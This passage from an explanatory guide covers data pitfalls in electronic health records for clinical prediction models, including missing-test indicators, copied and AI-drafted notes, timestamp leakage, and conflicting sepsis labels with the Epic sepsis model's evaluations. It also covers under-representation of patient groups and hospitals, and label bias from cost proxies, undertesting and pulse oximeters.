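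### When ordering habits change

Missingness indicators reflect what staff do, so they are reliable only while staff behaviour stays the same. Suppose a hospital orders a lactate test for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of these die (20%). Of the 800 without a test, 16 die (2%). A model whose only input is whether someone ordered the test has an AUROC of 0.77. The hospital then makes the test routine for everyone. The patients are no sicker than before, but the model now gives all 1,000 a risk of 20% and predicts 200 deaths where 56 occur. Its AUROC falls to 0.5 because every patient has the same predicted risk.

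Such changes are common. Agniel and colleagues cite campaigns to cut unnecessary tests in more than a dozen countries. They also cite financial incentives to screen for depression, which greatly increased new diagnoses. Laboratories change their opening hours and buy faster machines. Staff may also test some groups of patients less than others with the same illness, so an indicator could bring that unequal care into the model.

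Before relying on the indicators, a developer should train the model with and without them and compare both versions on data from a later year or another hospital. If the gain disappears on the new data, the developer should remove the indicators. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports control analyses measuring how much a recent model's predictions depended on the pattern of testing.

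Some gaps leave no empty cell in the record, as when a doctor notices that a patient is grey and confused but doesn't write it down. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe doctors who choose one treatment for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another for the rest. If the dataset lacks blood pressure, a quarter of the decisions look like errors, and a model trained to recommend treatment may learn to avoid those decisions. Benac and colleagues estimate how much hidden information would make the recorded decisions look sensible. Their method cannot recover that information, and it assumes that the doctors decided well.

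### Copied notes

Doctors often begin a progress note by copying the previous day's. Thornton and colleagues examined notes written in 2009 in one intensive care unit in Cleveland, and counted a note as copied if at least a fifth of its text matched an earlier one. By that measure, 82% of notes by residents (doctors in training) and 74% of notes by senior physicians were copied. De Andrade and colleagues took these figures from a 2013 narrative review.

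A larger and newer study, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022), measured duplication by counting words instead of notes. It analysed about 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Half of all the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient, and the duplicated share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020.

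A sentence copied into twelve notes counts twelve times in training, so patients with long stays influence the model more, and it is more likely to memorise their details. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that removing duplicates from web training text made models reproduce memorised passages about ten times less often. Copied text also goes out of date. If "day 2 of antibiotics" is still in the note on day 5, a model trained to write notes from such examples learns to repeat outdated facts.

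The effect is smaller for models that predict outcomes from notes. In a study of "note bloat", Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022) removed duplicated text from a public hospital database and retrained models for four prediction tasks. Removing the text usually did little harm and sometimes improved the results considerably. They also found that just adding duplicate notes to a patient's file could turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

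Software can find copied passages by comparing each note with the patient's earlier ones and flagging long identical runs of words. The developer keeps the first occurrence and cuts the rest. Some repeats are better marked than cut, because a doctor who repeats "allergic to penicillin" may have checked that it is still true. All of a patient's notes must go into the same set, either training or test, or the test will contain sentences the model has already seen.

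### Notes drafted by AI

AI drafting tools make copying harder to detect. A tool that summarises the earlier chart carries old information forward in new words, so a search for identical text will miss it. An ambient scribe drafts notes from the conversation and may include remarks that a doctor would have left out, so notes from before and after its introduction can differ even when the patients are similar.

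AI-written drafts also introduce a new kind of error, invented content. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. At that rate, if errors are independent, about one in three notes of 30 sentences would contain an invention. These drafts had not yet been reviewed by a doctor and came from models that have since been replaced, so the rate in today's signed notes is probably lower. But if a doctor overlooks an invented symptom, it becomes part of the record, and other doctors or tools may copy it.

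Training on such notes means training one model partly on another's output. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that rare content gradually disappears when each generation of a model is trained on text from the previous one. Hospital notes are a milder case because doctors edit the drafts and new patients add new facts. Even so, losing rare content would be especially harmful in a medical model, because that content includes unusual presentations of disease.

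Developers should ask the hospital which notes began as AI drafts, which version of the software wrote them and what the doctor changed. If the hospital kept no log, developers can compare the length of notes and the number of diagnoses per visit before and after the hospital adopted the software. Reserving some notes that doctors wrote without AI as a test set also helps, because a model trained on AI drafts will look good if it is tested on more AI drafts.

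### Wrong times and hindsight

Monitors, infusion pumps, laboratory machines and the hospital record each have their own clock. The review cites delays of about 30 milliseconds between a device's reading and its time stamp. Such a delay doesn't matter for a blood test, but it can matter when matching a heartbeat to a pulse wave. A monitor whose clock is ten minutes slow is a bigger problem, because a fall in blood pressure may then appear to precede the drug that caused it.

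Many of these errors show up as impossible sequences, such as a result that precedes its sample or a dose recorded after the patient's death. A developer can also compare the same heart rates in the monitor's file and the nurses' chart, then shift the timestamps in one until the two line up. If the error varies, grouping the data into longer intervals is safer than trusting the exact order of events. The lasting solution is for the hospital to synchronise its devices to a master clock.

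Late entry is more common and harder to see. A nurse may measure a temperature at 22:20 and type it in an hour later. For many entries, the MIMIC databases store both the time the measurement applies to and the time it entered the system. Researchers studying the course of a disease need the measurement time, while developers of a warning system need the entry time because the system cannot use a value before someone has typed it in.

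Ignoring when an entry was added to the record can let a model train on information that wouldn't be available when it makes a prediction, a fault that machine-learning researchers call leakage. A billing code assigned after discharge is an obvious example. An antibiotic order is less obvious because it enters the record before the sepsis label. But the order means that a doctor already suspects infection, so a model that relies on it is repeating the doctor's suspicion.

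### A sepsis case hour by hour

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Researchers most often define it using Sepsis-3, which combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which suspected infection requires a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, the first given between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. Organ dysfunction is a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, a scale of organ failure, between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

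Suppose the woman with pneumonia, who arrived at 22:10, develops sepsis that night. The last two columns show whether a model running at 23:00 or at midnight could use each entry.

| Entry | Happened | Entered the record | At 23:00 | At midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, age 67 | 22:10 | 22:10 | Yes | Yes |
| Heart rate 118, fast breathing | 22:20 | 23:15 | No | Yes |
| Order for lactate and blood cultures | 22:30 | 22:30 | Yes, but it reveals suspicion | Yes, but it reveals suspicion |
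| High lactate | 22:35 | 22:55 | Yes | Yes |
| First antibiotic dose | 23:45 | 23:50 | No | Yes, but it reveals treatment |
| Creatinine 2.3 mg/dL (kidney damage, two SOFA points) | 00:05 | 00:30 | No | No |
| Second antibiotic dose | 07:45 | 07:50 | No | No |
| Bacteria grow in the culture | Two days later | Two days later | No | No |
| Billing code for sepsis | After discharge | After discharge | No | No |

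She meets the definition just after midnight, though researchers can establish this only in retrospect, because it depends on the second dose. A warning at 23:00 would come about an hour before that, but half an hour after the doctor had ordered cultures. The doctor would have learned something new only if the model had flagged her before 22:30, when the record contained little beyond her age and medical history. A researcher who filters by the time of measurement would also give the model her heart rate at 22:20, almost an hour before any live system could have had it.

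The onset time depends on a convention. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) dates the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or antibiotic, whichever comes first. That would put her onset at 22:30 and make the same warning half an hour late.

Two filters prevent most of these mistakes. One removes every entry that reached the record after the moment of prediction. The other limits scoring to predictions made before the first order for a culture, a lactate test or an antibiotic. A model that predicts something else, such as death in the unit, may reasonably use the antibiotic as an input, because it is not part of that label.

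### Why sepsis labels disagree

No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so every sepsis label depends on a rule written for some purpose. Billing codes exist for payment, and they can miss sepsis if a doctor treats pneumonia and low blood pressure without writing "sepsis". Agniel and colleagues note that payment policies can influence the choice of code, and that a diagnosis code is dated to when a doctor made the diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began. *ImputEHR* points out that the absence of a code may mean either that the patient did not have the disease or that the code is missing.

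Clinical definitions use test results and treatments instead. Dutta and colleagues compared three of these definitions by running the second version of a sepsis predictor from the records company Epic on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Doctors did not see the scores. The last two columns use the alert threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition | Written for | Visits labelled as sepsis | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Median warning |
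|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model and the patients were the same in every row, so a company could advertise 0.94 and a critic could report 0.85, both truthfully. The ranking of the definitions also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the most accurate alerts, partly because it labels more people as septic. The definitions disagree most about mild cases. Among 135,163 emergency patients who went home without admission, Sepsis-3 labelled 374 as septic, SEP-1 labelled 44, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires sustained antibiotic treatment, labelled 6.

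The choice of patients matters as much as the definition of sepsis. Those emergency patients made up 68% of all visits, and they are easy to rank below seriously ill patients, which raises the model's overall AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of Sepsis-3, which is that it requires cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed is therefore labelled as not having sepsis, and a model that correctly flagged her would be scored as wrong. Small numbers of wrong labels can also have large effects. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared automatically selected pneumonia patients with a carefully checked set. Errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured death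 rate. Narrower criteria helped, but they may have introduced another bias that would be hard to measure.

Published scores for different models are therefore hard to compare. In *Dynamic Prediction of Patient Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit*, Lapp, Roper and colleagues (2023) reviewed 36 models, 12 of them for sepsis and its complications, and warned that definitions of the outcome vary between studies. A developer should choose the definition before training, based on what the hospital will do when an alert sounds, and also report the results under at least one other definition. Doctors should also read a sample of charts. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 charts, but even if all 35 labels were right, up to about 9% of the labels in the full dataset could still be wrong.

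### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model combined several of these faults. The company released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model was based on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

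In 2021 a University of Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught a third of the septic patients, and 12% of its alerts were right. The bottom of Epic's own range was 0.76, but that figure came from different patients and different labels. The January 2026 review wrongly presents the two figures as a fall from 0.76 to 0.63 and credits them to a different review.

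The labels may account for much of the gap. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study from another hospital that fits this explanation, since it also used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83.

The other problem was hindsight, because the first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. When a second Michigan study in 2024 scored only the predictions made before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) described this as no better than a coin toss. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the external tests and reported an AUROC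 of 0.65.

Epic replied, in a statement reported by Anuja Vaidya, that most of these studies had examined its first-generation models. The second version, released in 2022, uses Sepsis-3 labels for training, and each hospital retrains it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. When they counted only warnings that came before the doctors' first order for a culture, lactate test or antibiotic, the new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so its warnings don't just reflect what doctors already suspected.

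The Massachusetts result is less clear. Dutta and colleagues saw no loss under Sepsis-3 when they cut the data off at the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut it off at the first lactate order. Precision rose in the same analysis, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed, so hindsight may explain only part of the fall.

The new model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Its scores are also unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded the septic patients this affected, who made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of the total at each site. Nobody has yet shown that the new model saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

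### Tests to run before training

| Test | Sign of a problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on missingness indicators alone | AUROC well above 0.5 | Keep the indicators only if they still help in a later year |
| Plot how often staff order each test, month by month | A sudden step | Train on data from after the change |
| Compare each note with the patient's earlier notes | Long identical passages | Keep the first copy, and keep each patient on one side of the split |
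| Compare notes from before and after AI drafting began | A jump in length or in diagnoses per visit | Mark the drafted notes, and test on notes doctors wrote unaided |
| Search for impossible sequences | Results before samples, doses after death | Correct the clock or use longer intervals |
| Remove entries that reached the record after the prediction | AUROC falls | Report the lower figure |
| Score only predictions made before the doctor acted | AUROC falls towards 0.5 | Remove inputs that reveal suspicion or treatment, and retrain |
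| Label the same patients under two definitions | Different patients or scores | Have doctors read a sample of charts, and report both results |

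## Which patients and hospitals the data leave out

A dataset can pass quality checks and still contain few patients like the ones a model will serve. The model may then work well on average but badly for those patients. For example, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that one system for detecting acute kidney injury performed worse for women because its training data included too few of them.

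### Comparing a dataset with the patients a model will serve

A dataset is representative only in relation to a particular population. For a medical model, this is the "intended use population", the people for whom the supplier says the system can be used. To measure how far the training data differ from this population, a developer can compare them with the last year's admissions at the hospital that will use the model, looking at age, sex, ethnicity, insurance, main disease and type of hospital. Insurance and hospital type matter because they affect which patients arrive and how ill they are when they do. If the university hospital in Salzburg wanted to predict deaths with a model trained on Boston's intensive-care patients, Sadeghi and colleagues provide most of the figures it would need for this comparison.

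| | Salzburg (target) | Boston (training data) |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 66 | 65 |
| Men | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| Died within 28 days | 9.9% | 15.2% |
| Median stay in intensive care | 1.5 days | 1.9 days |
| At least one additional disease on record | 47.6% | 83.8% |

The ages match closely, and the developer can correct the difference in sex by weighting. The difference in death rates is more serious, because a model trained on Boston's rate may overestimate the risk of death in Salzburg. The last row is misleading because the Salzburg database reports only primary diagnoses, so a model that uses additional diseases as an input would rate Salzburg's patients as healthier than they are.

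The table has no row for ethnicity or insurance, so a developer can't use it to compare either one. Alderman and colleagues warn that categories can also hide small groups by combining them into "other", and that researchers sometimes delete patients who do not fit a category, such as those whose gender is neither male nor female.

### Who is missing from the open intensive-care databases

Nearly all the open intensive-care databases come from the United States or western Europe, and researchers still often rely on MIMIC, which covers a single Boston teaching hospital. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (Najafi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.743 for a model trained and tested on that hospital's patients, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere.

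Most of these databases also leave out patients who were not admitted to intensive care. Some of those patients were too well to need it, some were too ill to benefit, and some needed a bed when none was free. A model trained only on admitted patients is trained without data on those whom doctors turned away, so it is a poor guide to who should be admitted. MIMIC-IV is an exception because it includes other patients from the same hospital.

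Researchers' own selection rules exclude still more people. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used only stays of at least 48 hours, because its model needs that much data. The median stay in Boston is 1.9 days, so this rule removes more than half of the stays there. The study also left out patients whose doctors had decided to limit life support, where the database recorded this.

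### Where the data for clinical AI come from

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026), the most recent broad survey, covers 171 studies, published up to January 2024, of AI systems that were approved or already in clinical use. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 28.7% had patients from China and 18.9% from the United States. High-income countries supplied 62.2% of the patient groups, upper-middle-income countries 32.9%, lower-middle-income countries 4.9% (about eight studies), and low-income countries none. Researchers evaluated the systems on these patients, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the training data.

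Many studies do not report enough to check who was included. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review of 390 studies of clinical AI, found that 84% gave no ethnic breakdown and 31% did not report gender. American studies reported ethnicity more often, but 44% still omitted it. The review's list of regions has no entry for Africa.

Medical imaging has a similar pattern. About 75% of public datasets of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe, according to *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026). A quarter of the 192 eye imaging datasets used to validate commercial products came from low- and middle-income countries, but *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) lists 27 from China and 15 from India, which leaves few from the other countries in that group. Only 21% of the 192 datasets reported ethnicity.

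### How little a small group can tell a developer

A group may be present in its correct proportion and still be too small to test. Take a dataset of 50,920 intensive-care patients, about as many as in an earlier release of MIMIC-IV, and a group that makes up 2% of them. If 10% of patients die and the model flags 70% of the deaths in advance (its sensitivity), the 95% margin of error on that figure depends on the number of deaths, n:

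margin = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

| | Patients | Deaths | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 50,920 | 5,092 | ±1.3 points |
| The 2% group | 1,018 | 102 | ±8.9 points |
| The 2% group in a test set of one-fifth of the patients | 204 | 20 | ±20 points |

The last row is the most realistic, because the developer needs most of the patients for training. If the measured sensitivity in this group is 70%, the model could be predicting anywhere from half to nine-tenths of the deaths. Reducing the margin of error to three percentage points would take about 900 deaths in the test set, and so about 9,000 patients from the group. Because the group makes up 2% of all patients, the test set alone would need about 450,000 patients, more than MIMIC-IV contains.

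A model's accuracy is harder to measure precisely for groups with few patients in the data. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) predicted deaths among 212,140 inpatients at Stanford, of whom 8,189 were Black. The AUROC was 0.82 for Black patients (95% interval 0.77 to 0.87) and 0.80 for white patients (0.79 to 0.82). The model could therefore have been noticeably worse or noticeably better for Black patients than for white patients.

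### Training in one place and testing in another

Models usually do worse on patients from outside the country or city where they were developed. In the studies that Chen and colleagues collected, AI systems were right in 82.9% of cases and clinicians in 77.3% when the patients came from that country or city. With patients from other places, the AI systems were right in 74.1% of cases and the clinicians in 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

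In lower-middle-income countries the figures were 76.7% for AI and 82.2% for clinicians. The difference was not significant, which Chen and colleagues interpret as possible parity, and they suggest that AI could be useful where resources are scarce. But the comparison included eight studies at most, so it could easily have missed a real five-point disadvantage for AI.

In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained six types of model separately on MIMIC-IV and on records from a university hospital in Dresden, then tested each on the other hospital's patients. The AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.06 to 0.12 in both directions. Logistic regression, the simplest model, had the smallest drop, and a neural network had the largest. Complex models can learn more of the practices particular to one hospital,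 which do not carry over to another.

Length-of-stay predictions transferred much less evenly. Boston models lost between 0.15 and 0.20 in Dresden, while Dresden models lost between 0.01 and 0.09 in Boston. A successful transfer in one direction therefore does not show that a model would work in the other. Models can also fail when they move from poorer countries to richer ones. Bohlen and colleagues cite a hepatitis B model that worked across Nigerian hospitals but failed in Australia.

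Pardo and colleagues ran the widest recent test of local retraining. They trained a neural network in Boston to predict death from 16 routine variables, then applied it to three other databases. They also retrained it on local patients and trained new models from scratch.

| AUROC for death | Boston model unchanged | Boston model retrained locally | New local model, typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
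| Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.974 | 0.963 |
| eICU | 0.834 | 0.955 | About 0.95 |
| Bern (HiRID) | 0.868 | 0.986 | About 0.97 |

In Amsterdam the unchanged model did no better than guessing. Pardo and colleagues checked the units and attribute this to differences in the patients and in how staff measured them. That may not be the whole explanation, since they also cite an earlier model that scored about 0.87 in Amsterdam without retraining. The unchanged model also kept Boston's scaling of the inputs, while the retrained one used Amsterdam's. Rescaling might have recovered some of the lost performance, but they did not test it alone.

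The high scores come from data on the last 48 hours of each stay, when patients are either close to death or about to leave the hospital. When the model used data ending 24 hours earlier, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91. Retraining also made the predicted probabilities unreliable, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them against its own death rate.

For predicting discharge within 48 hours, however, the unchanged Boston model scored between 0.55 and 0.65 elsewhere, while new local models scored between 0.72 and 0.82. Starting local training from the Boston model gave no consistent advantage, probably because discharge depends on free beds and local policy as well as on the patient's condition.

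A model can also score higher on data from outside the hospital where it was developed. *Interpretable gradient boosting machine model for predicting in-hospital mortality* (2026) describes a model for patients with sepsis and heart damage. Its AUROC was 0.751 on MIMIC-IV, 0.924 on eICU and 0.703 on a Chinese group. The paper attributes the eICU result partly to that database's higher death rate, but a higher death rate alone does not raise the AUROC. The confidence interval for the Chinese group, 0.573 to 0.841, was too wide to show whether the model performed worse there.

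### Reweighting, separate models or more data

A developer who finds that a model works badly for one group can give that group more weight in training, train a separate model for it, or collect more data. The first two require few resources, so developers tend to try them first.

Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training on all patients with several alternatives, on five prediction tasks using the Stanford records, MIMIC-III and eICU. They grouped patients by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. One alternative balanced the groups so that each appeared equally often in training. Another trained a separate model for each group. A third, distributionally robust optimisation, repeatedly adjusted the training to give more weight to whichever group the model performed worst on.

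These methods rarely did better than ordinary training for any group. On MIMIC-III and eICU, ordinary training was best overall, for the worst-served group, and for each group separately. There were some gains at Stanford, where balancing made the predicted risks more accurate for Black patients, but no method improved results consistently. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping poorly served groups may require more data or less noisy data.

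The small-group figures help explain this. If a developer counts each of the 1,018 patients ten times, the model still learns from the same 102 deaths. A separate model learns from those deaths alone and can't use the patterns the group shares with other patients.

Separate models for hospitals have generally worked better than separate models for groups of patients. Hospitals differ in what they measure and how they record it, and a local model can learn one hospital's practices. Those practices are mostly the same for patients of different ages or ethnicities within a hospital, so separate models for these groups offer less benefit.

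How much local data a hospital needs depends on the type of model. Bohlen and colleagues trained models on growing numbers of Dresden cases, with and without 55,832 cases from Boston. For predicting death, the models trained only on Dresden cases were better beyond about 500 local cases for logistic regression, 1,250 for a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, and 4,250 for boosted decision trees.

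This is consistent with the success of retraining in Amsterdam, because Bohlen and colleagues mixed the two hospitals' records, whereas Pardo and colleagues started from a Boston model and then trained it only on local patients. Starting from the Boston model also made training more reliable. Some of the local models trained from scratch failed to learn, and one run in Bern scored only 0.71.

A hospital with a few hundred cases should therefore try a simple local model first and compare it with an outside model that the hospital has retrained. Some hospitals may be unable to do even this. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a study of a commercial model used at three Dutch hospitals, describes local training as slow and costly, and says that hospitals with little data may struggle to reach the performance they want.

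### Newer and broader databases

The largest American effort to broaden the data is CHoRUS, part of the National Institutes of Health's Bridge2AI programme. Bridge2AI's *CHORUS Dataset Documentation* lists 14 academic centres that contribute records, bedside-monitor signals and processed notes, with scans and brain recordings still in preparation. The dataset grew from 23,400 admissions in November 2024 to over 45,000 by August 2025, according to AIM-AHEAD's *Bridge2AI for Clinical Care Informational Webinar Cohort 2*. CHoRUS includes information on patients' social circumstances and covers children, whom most of the open databases leave out. But every contributor is an American academic centre, so it adds little about small community hospitals and nothing about other countries.

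Another American dataset, CRITICAL, covers 371,365 patients from four centres, including one in Alabama. *The CRITICAL Records Integrated Standardization Pipeline (CRISP)* (2025) reports a median of 3.1 years of records per patient, so researchers can see what happened before and after intensive care. Before training on the combined data, a developer has to reconcile 150,671 different codes from 30 coding systems.

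Outside the United States and Europe, the new databases are fewer and narrower. Steil and colleagues built MIMIC-BR to better represent Latin American patients, in parallel with the Korean project K-MIMIC. All MIMIC-BR patients come from Einstein, a private hospital in São Paulo, while most Brazilians depend on the public health system. The team merged rare categories to protect privacy, and one of the database's ethnicity columns is empty, so users may be unable to check how well it represents Brazil. In China, Yuhuangding Hospital released the *YHD-HOSP dataset* (2026), but only as the data behind one study of critically ill patients, so it may lack much of what other projects need.

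None of these databases is African. The Nigerian hepatitis model shows that some African hospitals have usable records, but a developer who wants to test an intensive-care model on African patients would probably have to arrange it with a hospital directly.

### Documenting who is missing

People who build a dataset from hospital records often cannot fix its gaps, because they did not choose who came to the hospital. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (2026) recommends describing the gaps so that others can judge whether the data suit their purpose.

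The most detailed guidance is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations that Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024. In the first online round, 194 people voted on the drafts, and 26 people settled the final wording at a meeting. The recommendations are voluntary, although a regulator or funder could require them.

Eighteen of the recommendations are for the people who create datasets. They should explain why the dataset exists and where the data came from, including how the health system is funded and who can use it, and say if any of this information is missing. The other eleven are for developers, who should identify the groups most likely to have worse outcomes in the intended use and test the model on each. Some groups may combine characteristics, such as older women, which makes them even smaller and the margins of error wider.

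In MIMIC-BR's documentation, Steil and colleagues tell users that emergency visits are missing and that 34 columns are empty, but they do not explain why the database records so few deaths.

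## How records carry unequal care into a model

A model can learn the wrong things about some patients even when its dataset includes every kind of patient in the right proportion. If doctors test patients in one group less, believe them less or treat them differently, the records reflect that care as well as the illness, and a model cannot easily separate the two. Collecting more records from the same hospital does not help, because the new ones have the same fault.

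### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give very sick patients extra nursing and appointments, and they use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital, which automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% for its programme.

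At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care over the following year, as a proxy for illness. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as difficulties with transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

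The study's best-known estimate is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual later illnesses, which a real model would have to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on three different labels, which gives a more realistic estimate.

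| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though the model then found fewer of the most expensive patients. Review by doctors raised that share much less. Primary care doctors could enrol patients with lower scores, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been enrolled at random within each score band.

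A developer whose only available label is cost can still reduce the bias. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, kept the cost label but removed past costs and demographic details from the inputs. They used a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year.

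*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost is the wrong stand-in for need, even though it would pass the usual tests of a valid measure. Cost is a tempting label because hospitals record it reliably and it rises with illness. A model trained on an accurate label can still do harm if the hospital uses its predictions badly. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model that predicted length of stay so that case managers could concentrate on patients likely to leave soon. The model learned that people from poorer postcodes stay longer, so using it would have steered help away from them, and the developers abandoned it before use.

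### Who gets tested

Suppose 10% of the patients in each of two groups, A and B, have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the sick patients in group A but only 50% in group B. The test is always right, and anyone without a positive result is labeled healthy in the hospital's data.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Cases in the record | 80 (8%) | 50 (5%) |
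| Sick patients labelled healthy | 20 | 50 |

A model trained on these records learns that group A has 1.6 times the risk of group B, although the true risks are equal. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would not expose the error, because its predictions of 8% and 5% would match their records. If doctors then use the model to decide whom to test, they may test even fewer patients in group B, and the next dataset will understate the disease further. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes this feedback loop. Dividing group B's 5% by 0.5, the share of its sick patients who were tested, would give the true 10%. But the hospital does not know that share, because it cannot count the sick patients nobody tested.

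Measured differences are smaller than in this example. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency visits by Black and White patients in Michigan and in Boston, where the data came from MIMIC-IV. In Boston, staff ordered a blood count in 69.6% of White patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits. Among visits matched by age, sex, complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency), the gap fell from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients also had blood cultures slightly more often (10.3% against 9.5%), which matters for models that predict infection. Black patients were tested more often for troponin, a sign of heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%).

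Triage scores could themselves be biased, but leaving them out of the matching gave similar results. The study cannot show which group received the right amount of testing, because some of the extra tests may have been unnecessary.

Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, found little sign of undertesting among 15,601 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV. Black patients had somewhat higher odds than White patients of getting a lactate test on the first day (odds ratio 1.19), and women had 6% fewer lactate tests than men over their stay. However, the study included only patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition, so it leaves out anyone whose sepsis went unnoticed.

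The gaps differ in size and direction from test to test, so a developer has to check each test used to define the label. Training only on patients who had the test avoids the false negatives, but Chang and colleagues warn that this may discard most of the data and that the model would not apply to untested patients.

### Oximeters and the wording of notes

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. In a 2020 study in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with laboratory measurements of arterial blood. Doctors usually find a reading between 92% and 96% reassuring. At a Michigan hospital, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

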